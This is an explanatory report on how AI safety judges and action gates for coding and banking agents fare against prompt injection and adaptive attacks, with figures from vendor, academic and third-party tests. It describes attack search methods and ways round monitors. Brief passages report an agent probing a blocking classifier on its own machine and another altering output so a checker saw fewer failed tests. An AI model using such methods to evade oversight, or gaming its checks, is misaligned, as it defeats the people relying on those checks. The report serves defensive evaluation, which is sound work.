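In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), another model rewrote the replies in a new style, with no attempt to deceive anyone. Rewriting the replies as stories raised the false-negative rate by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench judge, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard became stricter instead, and its false-positive rate rose by 6 points. Bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate. People's judgments of the same replies barely changed with the style, which is good evidence that the stories were as harmful as the originals.

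*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on Chinese text. One kind of wordplay got most unsafe replies past all seven, but other failures were specific to particular judges. Some judges seemed to react to the type of task rather than the content of the reply. They treated a request to transform a text as low risk, even when the result still glamorised smoking. PolyGuard made the opposite error, flagging nearly every safe reply in several role-playing formats.

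Rewording the judge's own rules can also change its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four judges the same policy in different words, after certifying that the versions were equivalent. Three of the four changed their verdicts significantly more often than chance variation would explain, and for Gemini-Flash the excess was 7.6%. The structure of the policy seemed to matter as well as its content. Attackers can't normally exploit this because they can't edit a gate's rules, but a developer who tidies up the rules may change decisions without meaning to.

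A likely cause of this is the same kind of shortcut that makes agents confuse roles. In a judge's training data, certain styles nearly always go with safe replies, so the judge can get most examples right by responding to the style. It makes mistakes when the style and content don't match. Sending low-confidence verdicts to a person may not catch these mistakes, because the judge may make them with high confidence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports that guard models tend to be overconfident and that their confidence becomes less reliable on jailbreaks and on replies from unfamiliar models.

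None of these studies tested a gate on tool calls. A gate that reads a whole conversation receives at least as much prose as a safety judge, so it is likely to have similar faults. The results are weaker evidence about a gate that reads only short, structured calls.

### Training a gate to judge effects

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) proposes training guard models to give replies with the same meaning the same label, however they are phrased. The paper counts a reply as flipped if even one of its paraphrases changes the label. This measure suits security because an attacker needs only one paraphrase that works.

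The method depends on knowing which texts mean the same thing. The researchers had a model write the paraphrases and then discard those that changed the meaning. On a standard test, this filter was right more than 90% of the time when it rated two texts as very similar, so some of the remaining pairs may still have differed in meaning. They added two smaller sets that people had written and checked. They also tested accuracy on replies that people had labelled, because a guard could be perfectly consistent by labelling everything safe.

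A gate can also be trained on deliberate attacks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in March 2026 Unit 42, the research lab of security company Palo Alto Networks, got judge models to approve violations about 99% of the time, and that retraining could reduce this to near zero. The developer of a retrained gate needs someone to search for new attacks to find out how much it has improved, because it may only have learned to recognise the old ones.

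The results for Claude and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b show that a judge can be almost unaffected by changes that defeat others. The verdicts of a gate like that might barely vary with wording across the tested range, so an attacker would have to search longer, perhaps much longer. Wordings outside that range may still change the verdict, since training covers only a sample of possible wordings.

A gate also can't judge some effects because the text doesn't determine them. For example, whether an £84 payment is fraudulent depends on who owns the account. Training can teach the gate to disregard a reassuring sentence about the account, but it can't establish who the owner is. Better judgment of effects also wouldn't correct auto mode's mistakes about consent, because the gate had already recognised the danger in those cases.

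### Many attempts

Suppose a screen stops 95% of the wordings an attacker might use, so that each try has a 5% chance of passing. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the others, then

probability of at least one pass in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

where q is the chance of passing on each try. With q at 5%, the attacker gets through at least once in 10 tries with a probability of 40%, and in 50 tries with a probability of 92%.

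Real tests often give lower figures than this. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 9.5% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 5–6%. The benchmark tests an agent's own resistance rather than a gate, but the arithmetic is the same. Anthropic calls the 100 attempts adaptive in its engineering post, but the fuller account in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that the attacker did not revise each attempt after seeing how Opus 4.7 responded to the last. Gray Swan took the attacks from ones people had written in earlier contests, choosing those that had worked on several models.

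Rounding could explain the gap between 9.5% and 5–6%, so the gap doesn't prove that the attempts weren't independent. A reported rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, for which the formula gives between 4.9% and 13.9% after 100 attempts. The system card gives the measured result as 6.0% when the model reasoned before acting and 4.8% when it didn't. A single-attempt rate of 0.06% would produce about 6% if the attempts were fully independent, but so would an average rate of 0.09% if all the weakness were in two of the test's 19 scenarios.

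The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a single-attempt rate of 4.7% for that older model, which is large enough that rounding doesn't matter. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives raw counts for a newer Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
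| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Fable 5.1, rounded | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |
| Fable 5.1, from counts | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

The difference for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts is far too large to come from rounding, but rounding explains all of the difference for Fable 5.1. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 5 of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and using that rate in the formula removes the apparent gap. Those runs include 1,653 in which a safety filter had passed the request to an older model. Five successes are also too few to show whether the attempts were independent.

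Attempts are not independent, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. Overall, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes, about 15 of them, were in the same scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance, about 9 of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success. The attacker's chance per attempt was about 7.5% in the one scenario and too low to measure in the other 13.

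A gate might miss half of all wordings for one in ten kinds of request, and none for the rest. Its average miss rate would be 5%, the same as the screen above. After 50 tries against a randomly chosen request, an attacker's chance of success would be about 10% rather than 92%. But an attacker who can choose the request will soon find the weak kind, and will usually succeed there within two or three tries. A low average miss rate across test scenarios is therefore reassuring only if attackers can't choose among them.

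The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. It assumes that later tries are no more likely to work than the first, but an attacker who learns from refusals will improve. Once an attack works, it may also keep working. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same prompt succeeded 24 times out of 25, so an attacker who had found it would rarely need to look for another.

### Limits and alarms

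A gate can make it harder to search for a wording that passes by limiting the number of refusals. In the design that Anthropic described in March, auto mode stops an agent after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Such a limit adds most to a gate that already misses few attacks. If a gate misses 5% of independent wordings, an attacker has a 14% chance of success in 3 tries and a 64% chance in 20. If it misses 0.1%, the chance in 20 tries is 2%.

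Alarms can do more, because they can end the whole attack and not just one session. Suppose that each try passes with probability q, and that each failed try has a probability d of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens,

probability of success = q ÷ (q + d − qd).

If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing the gate (q = 5%) and refusals never raise an alarm, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If one refusal in five triggers a response that stops the attacker, the chance of success falls to 21%. If half do, it falls to 9.5%. Anthropic makes a similar point about its automated tests, which give the attacker many attempts at a known target. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setup, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

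A limit on failed attempts works only if the failures happen where the defender can count them. An attacker can send one email to each of a thousand people without any single session reaching its limit. If anyone can buy the product, the attacker can practise on their own copy and send only the version that works. The first attempt on the victim's system may then succeed.

The agent itself may test what the gate will approve. An early version of Claude Opus 5, blocked by a faulty classifier, ran the classifier on its own machine to find out which part of its input was causing the refusal. In another rare case, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its output so that a model checking its work would see less evidence of failed tests. Both agents were trying to finish their jobs, and no attacker was involved, but a hijacked agent could use the same skills for an attacker. A counter that records only official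 refusals would miss tests that an agent runs on its own machine.

Alarms that depend on refusals also miss any attack the gate allows. Anthropic notes that once an injection has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only an authorised request that succeeded. After the phishing exercise, its staff were discussing the working prompt on Slack, an office messaging service, when someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack too. They added a canary, a distinctive piece of text that would show up if an agent picked up the prompt. This kind of alarm doesn't depend on the gate recognising the attack, but someone has to know about the attack first.

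### Attacks that have already moved the agent

A gate only has to stop attacks that have already worked on the agent, and it can miss a far larger share of those than of all attacks. Suppose a test uses 1,000 bills with injected instructions, 800 worded crudely and 200 worded carefully.

| | Bills | Agent obeys | Gate's miss rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude wording | 800 | 5%, or 40 bills | 2% | about 1 |
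| Careful wording | 200 | 60%, or 120 bills | 30% | 36 |

The agent obeys 160 of the 1,000 bills, or 16%. The gate's miss rate, averaged over all the wordings, is 7.6%. Multiplying these two rates predicts 12 successful attacks, but the table shows 37. The gate missed 23% of the 160 proposals that reached it, three times its average, because most of them came from the careful wordings that it handles badly.

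A gate that reads the bill or the agent's justification could plausibly have this problem, since the text that misled the agent can mislead the gate too. A gate that reads neither can still have it, because careful wordings may work on the agent by asking for a small change, such as a different account number, which is also harder to notice in a tool call. Anthropic acknowledges that an injection that hijacks the agent has some chance of also getting past auto mode's gate.

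The link could also run the other way. Blunt commands sometimes work very well on agents, as the tests of saved notes showed, and they often lead to actions so far from the user's request that a gate would easily stop them. The gate's miss rate on real proposals would then be lower than its average. But an attacker who knows about the gate will discard those commands and keep the ones that pass, so it's safer to assume the true rate is higher than the average.

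Comparing tests with and without a safeguard gives a rough estimate of the rate that matters. In Anthropic's latest coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The safeguard was an input screen, a set of probes that look for injections in tool results, but the calculation would be the same for a gate.

| Model, with reasoning on | Attack success without probes | With probes | Share of successful attacks that remained |
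|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 22% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 25% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 15% |

With the probes, between a seventh and a quarter as many attacks succeeded. This is an estimate, because the two columns come from separate runs rather than from the same attacks with and without the probes. For Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning off, success rose slightly with the probes, from 0.15% to 0.20%, or from about 12 successes to 16. Numbers this small vary by chance, and the probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker.

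Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then left it unchanged, so it wasn't searching for injections that would pass these probes. An attacker that did search for them would probably get a larger share of its injections past the probes than the table shows.

Anthropic says auto mode's probes and gate "fail independently" because the probes check incoming data and the gate checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points should make shared failures less common, but it doesn't make the two results statistically independent. That would require the gate to do equally well on attacks the probes catch and attacks they miss. Anthropic switched both layers on together in its browser tests, so the results can't show whether it does.

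### Agents and gates from the same family

Wording that works on the agent seems more likely to work on the gate too when both models come from the same developer, because such models are often trained on similar data with similar methods. Auto mode's gate ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the agents it checked were also Claude models. Codex's reviewer and agent both come from OpenAI.

Anthropic's browser tests suggest that attacks carry over unevenly between models. Professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on other Claude models with reasoning on and no safeguards. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on Opus 4.7, 50.7% on Sonnet 4.6, and only 5.9% on Claude Mythos Preview. Later results on the same number of scenarios also varied widely, with 29.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. A shared developer is thus a poor guide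 to whether two models share a weakness. All of these models were acting as agents that read the hostile page, so Sonnet 4.6 might do much better as a gate that never receives the page.

Using another company's model for the gate should still help with faults specific to one model. The addition that misled GPT-4o-mini so often had almost no effect on Claude, and Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b differed just as clearly. But some attacks work on models from many companies. Gray Swan filled a benchmark with attacks chosen for that property, and the wordplay in the Chinese test got past all seven judges.

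A developer could also require two gates to approve each action. If each gate missed 10% of dangerous actions and their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. If half of each gate's misses came from a shared fault, at least 5% would get past both. Requiring both approvals would also block more of honest users' actions, because two false-positive rates of 0.4% could add up to 0.8%.

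Choosing unrelated models also can't supply information that neither receives, such as who owns the account on the electricity bill.

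## How gates perform when attackers adapt

Developers often test a defence on a published list of attacks. Such a test is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and developers can use it to compare products on the same texts. But the listed attacks usually predate the defence, while a real attacker can keep changing a text until it works.

### What a fixed list measures

Let s(x) be the probability that an injected text x leads to the action the attacker wants. A test on a fixed list of n texts measures the average:

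result on a fixed list = [s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)] ÷ n.

An attacker needs only one text that works, so the relevant measure of an adaptive attack is the highest success rate, s(x), among the texts the attacker can find. If one text in a thousand always works and the other 999 never do, the average success rate is 0.1% but the maximum is 100%.

Published lists of prompt injections become easier to block over time, as AgentDojo's has, because models and screens learn to recognise well-known texts. Testing a gate only against such a list can therefore overstate its security. Cryptographers avoid a similar mistake by assuming that the attacker knows how the system works, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883.

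Adaptive tests are limited by how well the attacker searches. Although a successful attack proves that a working injection exists, a failed one may only mean that the attacker was unskilled or ran out of attempts. A better attacker could therefore raise the measured attack success rate.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. All their attacks used the same loop: propose a text, score how close it came to working, keep the best attempts and build on them. They ran this loop in four ways:

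- Gradient methods calculate from a model's internal numbers which tokens to change. They need access to those numbers, and the researchers found them unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding it for better attacks. The attacker had 32 sessions of five attempts for each test item.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model comment on the results.
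- Human attackers write and revise the texts themselves. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Attack success after automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | above 95% |
| Sandwich defence | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
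| StruQ | Trains the agent | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the input | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the input | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a simple test task | above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks, and the adaptive attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time. The tests used different tasks and measures, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Still, fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. AgentDojo's standard texts worked about 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods.

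Human competitors did even better than the automated search. On a subset of scenarios used to compare them, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors in all of them. The competitors' figure counts a scenario as broken if any one of them succeeded, so a typical person would not necessarily succeed every time.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger might lack. The automated search received each screen's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who plants a sentence in an electricity bill usually learns only whether the money arrives. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers these advantages because they wanted to know whether each defence could be relied on, not how hard it would be to beat.

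None of the twelve defences is a gate that compares a proposed action with the user's request, but MELON comes closest. It runs the agent a second time with summarising the data as its only task. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as prompted by the data and flags it. The attack search found texts that caused the harmful call only in the real run, so MELON did not flag it.

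The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting an input screen because of its score on a fixed list of attacks, but weaker evidence about gates. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes. A screen could have caught them only by also blocking many legitimate notes, while a gate might still have detected that the resulting action was unrelated to the user's request.

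The attacks also got past several screens used together. Nasr and colleagues still recommend screens as one layer of a defence, because screens are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

### A perfect score on weak benchmarks

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested the benchmarks by building a very simple defence and measuring how well it scored. One part, the Sanitizer, is a prompted model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. The other, the Minimizer, removes from the agent's tool calls any private details that the user's task doesn't need.

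Against AgentDojo's "important message" attack, with GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 57.7% to zero. The Minimizer, which edits actions and so works at the same point as a gate, cut attack success to 18.2%. With no attack, the agent completed 83.0% of its tasks without either defence, 74.1% with the Sanitizer and 70.0% with the Minimizer. In a separate count, the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of injections and raised no false alarms.

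The researchers concluded that the benchmark was too easy and built a three-stage attack. It starts with AgentDojo's own texts and, if those fail, tries seven templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy background information. If the templates also fail, a language model that has been told about the defence revises the attack for ten rounds. The researchers ran the attack on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, against the Sanitizer and against PromptArmor, another screen that uses a prompted model.

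| Total attack success | AgentDojo's texts | With disguised templates | With adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mainly on the templates, a new fixed list of attacks, so attackers could get past it without adapting to its verdicts. The Sanitizer did much better, but it let 30% of attacks through despite a perfect score on the standard test.

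Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found scoring errors in benchmarks. In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail. In another task, the agent failed if it sent one extra message, even if the right person had received the right message. Correcting such errors raised GPT-4o's completion rate under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

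Errors can also make agents look more vulnerable than they are. Agent Security Bench, another test set, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure whether the agent can still do its job, so a defence that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

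### An attacker with six rounds

Nasr and colleagues' attacks are difficult to repeat because they took a lot of computing power and often human help. AutoDojo automates an attack that takes much less computing power. The attack has no information about which defence it faces or the user's exact request, and its only feedback is how often each injected text succeeds.

AutoDojo gives a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ranked list of earlier injection texts. The model suggests why they worked or failed and writes a new one. AutoDojo then tests the new text on several user requests that lead the agent to the same document, because a real attacker has to plant one text without knowing who will read it or why. After six rounds, the best new text becomes the attack.

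Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo against ten defences. The table gives results for four of them, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and is easily misled.

| Defence | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of AutoDojo's new ones. AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so PIGuard cut its success rate by about half. A developer who saw only the fixed-attack results would have expected complete protection.

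PIGuard's result also depended on the agent it protected. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is harder to mislead, AutoDojo succeeded against the same screen only 4.6% of the time. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of attempts without any defence, so its success rate was close to zero with every defence that Ma and colleagues paired with that model, whether or not the defence was effective.

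DRIFT is the closest of the four to a gate, because it restricts the agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request. It also uses a language model to judge whether instructions found in data conflict with that request. AutoDojo more than doubled the success rate against it on each of the three main agents, though the highest figure was still only 9.0%. (Progent, which relies on permission rules, kept its low rate.)

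DRIFT's protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. PIGuard and Protect AI cut task completion by a quarter to a half for every agent, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

PIGuard did worst when users delegated the most. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the action to a document. If the user has asked the agent to work through a to-do list, an attacker can add an item to it, and that item contains very little that a screen for suspicious commands could flag.

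### Goals close to the user's task

AutoDojo varies an attack's wording but keeps its goal, whereas Gong and colleagues varied the goal, as in their workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. In one banking task, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The benchmark's usual attacker wants the agent to change the user's password. Gong and colleagues tried injections requesting a payment of 51, or the right amount a day late.

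One study tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per test item. Every model was more vulnerable when the attacker's goal was close to the user's task than when it was one of the usual goals. On language tasks such as answering questions and summarising, attacks' success rate was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer, and 1.7 to 17.3 points higher when the attacker wanted a harmful one. The models' ranking also changed with the kind of goal, so a ranking based on one set of goals may not hold for another.

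The researchers chose these attacks in advance and used the same ones on every model. An attacker who revised them would probably do better. The researchers also ran the agents without a gate, so the results don't measure how many of the altered actions a gate would have approved.

A gate should easily catch the password change, since the user asked only for a payment. The payment of 51 is harder to catch, because the user never stated the amount and a gate like auto mode's doesn't receive the record of earlier Spotify payments. A benchmark that tests only password changes and similar goals will therefore probably overstate how well such a gate protects a banking agent.

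### Swarms of attacking agents

By autumn 2026, the newest models resisted most known attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a November study from Google DeepMind, reports that less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's human competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers wanted to know whether the problem was solved or attackers had stopped improving.

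One set of 100 scenarios gives the attacker a goal that is harmless and irrelevant to the user's task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected text tries to make it record someone's blood pressure and heart rate. If the goal is harmful, a model may start to follow the injected instruction and then refuse because it is dangerous. That refusal would count as resistance to injection, even though the model had failed to distinguish the user's instructions from the attacker's. A harmless goal gives the model no danger to refuse, so the scenarios test only whether it ignores instructions in its data.

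Kurakin and colleagues write that harmless steps can combine into a harmful action. Listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs for an administrator, but together they amount to a ransomware attack.

The attacker was a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team started with a different strategy, and each agent could test 20 texts, for a total of 320 attempts per scenario. The agents posted notes for one another and could look up the best attempts so far. They received partial credit when, for example, the model called the right tool with the wrong values. A real attacker would rarely get that feedback. An attempt counted as a success only if the tool call was almost exactly what the attacker wanted.

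The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, ran the attacking agents.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Roughly doubling the number of attempts raised the attackers' success against Gemini 4 Argon from 13% of scenarios to 34%, so still more attempts might well have broken more scenarios. The attacker's ability mattered too. When three weaker Gemini models ran the swarm, none of them broke any Gemini 4 Argon scenario in 150 attempts. A test with an older, weaker attacker could therefore have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score.

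These results are for the models alone, because the researchers turned off the separate safeguards that Google normally runs alongside Gemini. A gate would probably stop many of these attacks easily, since recording a heart rate has nothing to do with booking a tutor. However, Gemini 4 Argon was better than the weaker attackers at making the unrelated action look like something the user's task required. That disguise might also work on a gate that reads tool outputs or the agent's explanations.

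In a smaller test that left Google's safeguards on, the researchers used GLM-5.3 to run the attack against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. It succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 attempts, while an existing open-source attack succeeded in 2. The success rates may be low because of the safeguards, the weaker attacker or the small number of attempts, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

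### How people compare with auto mode

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published its own evidence on the safety of auto mode, a week before making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic mainly examined whether auto mode is at least as safe as asking the user for approval, a lower bar than stopping every attack.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The testers refused 13.6% of them, and auto mode blocked 89%.

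Anthropic's figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for one to catch were apparently harder for the other too.

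Fatigue explains some of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But even 17% is low. Developers protecting their own projects might be more careful than the testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. On the other hand, people often pay more attention than usual when they know they're being evaluated.

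The study is good evidence that auto mode is better than a tired person at spotting an obviously dangerous command. It's much weaker evidence about prompt injection, because nobody was revising the commands to get them past the gate. It also doesn't include a false-positive rate, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model rated the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different jobs. The figures are also shares of flagged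 sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode more directly in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats to safety and a broad range of other failures. This test measures how often the gate itself misses an attack, because the result doesn't depend on whether an agent would have fallen for an injection.

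Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic responded mainly by having Claude Code collect more facts for the gate, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The gate caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This total includes the attacks that Apollo had shared, so the unshared ones are a fairer test. If the gate had also missed 12% of those at first, the expected new rate would be

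(12% × 0.5) + (88% × 0.02) = 7.8%.

Most of the improvement therefore seems to have carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't worked on. But the retest compared the old and new versions on the same attacks, so it doesn't show how many attacks the new version would miss if someone spent another two weeks looking for its weaknesses.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, since Apollo designed the attacks to make the gate fail. That warning is reasonable for an agent's own mistakes, which are rarely as deceptive. For deliberate attacks, the miss rate could be higher or lower than 7%, depending on how much effort the attacker puts in.

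### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a third test comparing Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. It ran 72 scenarios with indirect injections ten times each and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. A successful attack would have stolen data, committed fraud or obtained a password.

| Agent | Without auto mode or Auto-review | With auto mode or Auto-review |
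|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The attacks came from a search for texts that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model not in the comparison. They were therefore new to every product, but the test was not adaptive because nobody revised them to beat auto mode, Auto-review or any of the models in the table.

Both products used the same browser tools, which Trajectory Labs had built. These tools lacked the safeguards in the two companies' own browser extensions, so results with those extensions could differ. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks where it operated a browser through screenshots than on tasks where tools returned text. By the time Anthropic published the results, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, which Anthropic notes might perform differently.

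When every attack in a test fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. For n independent attempts, the usual upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, the rate at which there would still be a 5% chance that all of them fail. For 720 attempts, that limit is about 0.4%.

But the ten attempts in a scenario are unlikely to be independent. In Anthropic's earlier test of Opus 5 operating a computer, all the successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. If repeating a scenario adds no new information, n is only 72, and the limit rises to about 4%. The correct limit is probably between the two. Both limits apply only to attacks of the kind Trajectory Labs tried.

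The Claude results are also poor evidence about auto mode's gate, because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left it almost nothing to stop, just as Claude Haiku 4.5 left little for the defences in AutoDojo. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or 2 times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. At that rate, there would be about a 13% chance of no successes in another 2,160 attempts even if auto mode did nothing.

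A better test of the gate would use an agent against which the attacks often succeed. Opus 4.7 would have been a natural choice, because the search had tailored the attack texts to it. The attacker would also need to revise the texts against the agent and the gate together.

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded often enough to show a difference. They succeeded 137 times (19.03%) in Full Access, the mode Trajectory Labs used for comparison, and 42 times (5.83%) with the reviewer, so about three in ten of the otherwise successful attacks remained. That fraction isn't the reviewer's false-negative rate. Full Access also removes Codex's usual sandbox, which may have stopped some of the attacks on its own, and some of the 42 successes may have involved actions that never went to the reviewer.

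### Anthropic's case and Willison's doubts

Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to auto mode is worse. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. A sandbox would be safer, but Anthropic says it takes a lot of upkeep because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

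This is a strong argument for replacing habitual approval with auto mode. Cat Wu of Anthropic made a larger claim in July, telling an audience that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The published tests don't support that as a general statement, since the gate missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 7% of Apollo's attacks. Anthropic was more cautious in its announcement, where it acknowledged that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

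Willison replied the next day. He agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action, but he points to the 11% and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He worries especially about harmful third-party software that an agent installs or runs as a seemingly normal part of a project, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. Later that month, wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported successful attacks outside the Trajectory Labs scenarios, though only in a small sample.

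Willison predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and says he would be glad to be wrong. He prefers to run agents without access to any data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker took control, a protection that doesn't depend on a second model's verdict.

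## Permission rules that do not depend on wording

A permission rule is a limit that ordinary code enforces without consulting a model. The simplest kind is the one Willison prefers, which keeps harmful tools out of an agent's reach. If the banking agent's payment tool accepts only accounts that the user has saved, no wording on the electricity bill can make it pay another one. The attacker may persuade the agent to propose the payment and a gate to approve it, but neither model can add to the user's saved accounts.

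### From more AI to two models

Willison had doubts about using one model to check another, and in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022) he extended them to any defence that relies on more AI. He has since argued that catching 99% of attacks would be an excellent score in most uses of AI but is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Programmers wouldn't accept a defence against SQL injection that failed once in every hundred attempts.

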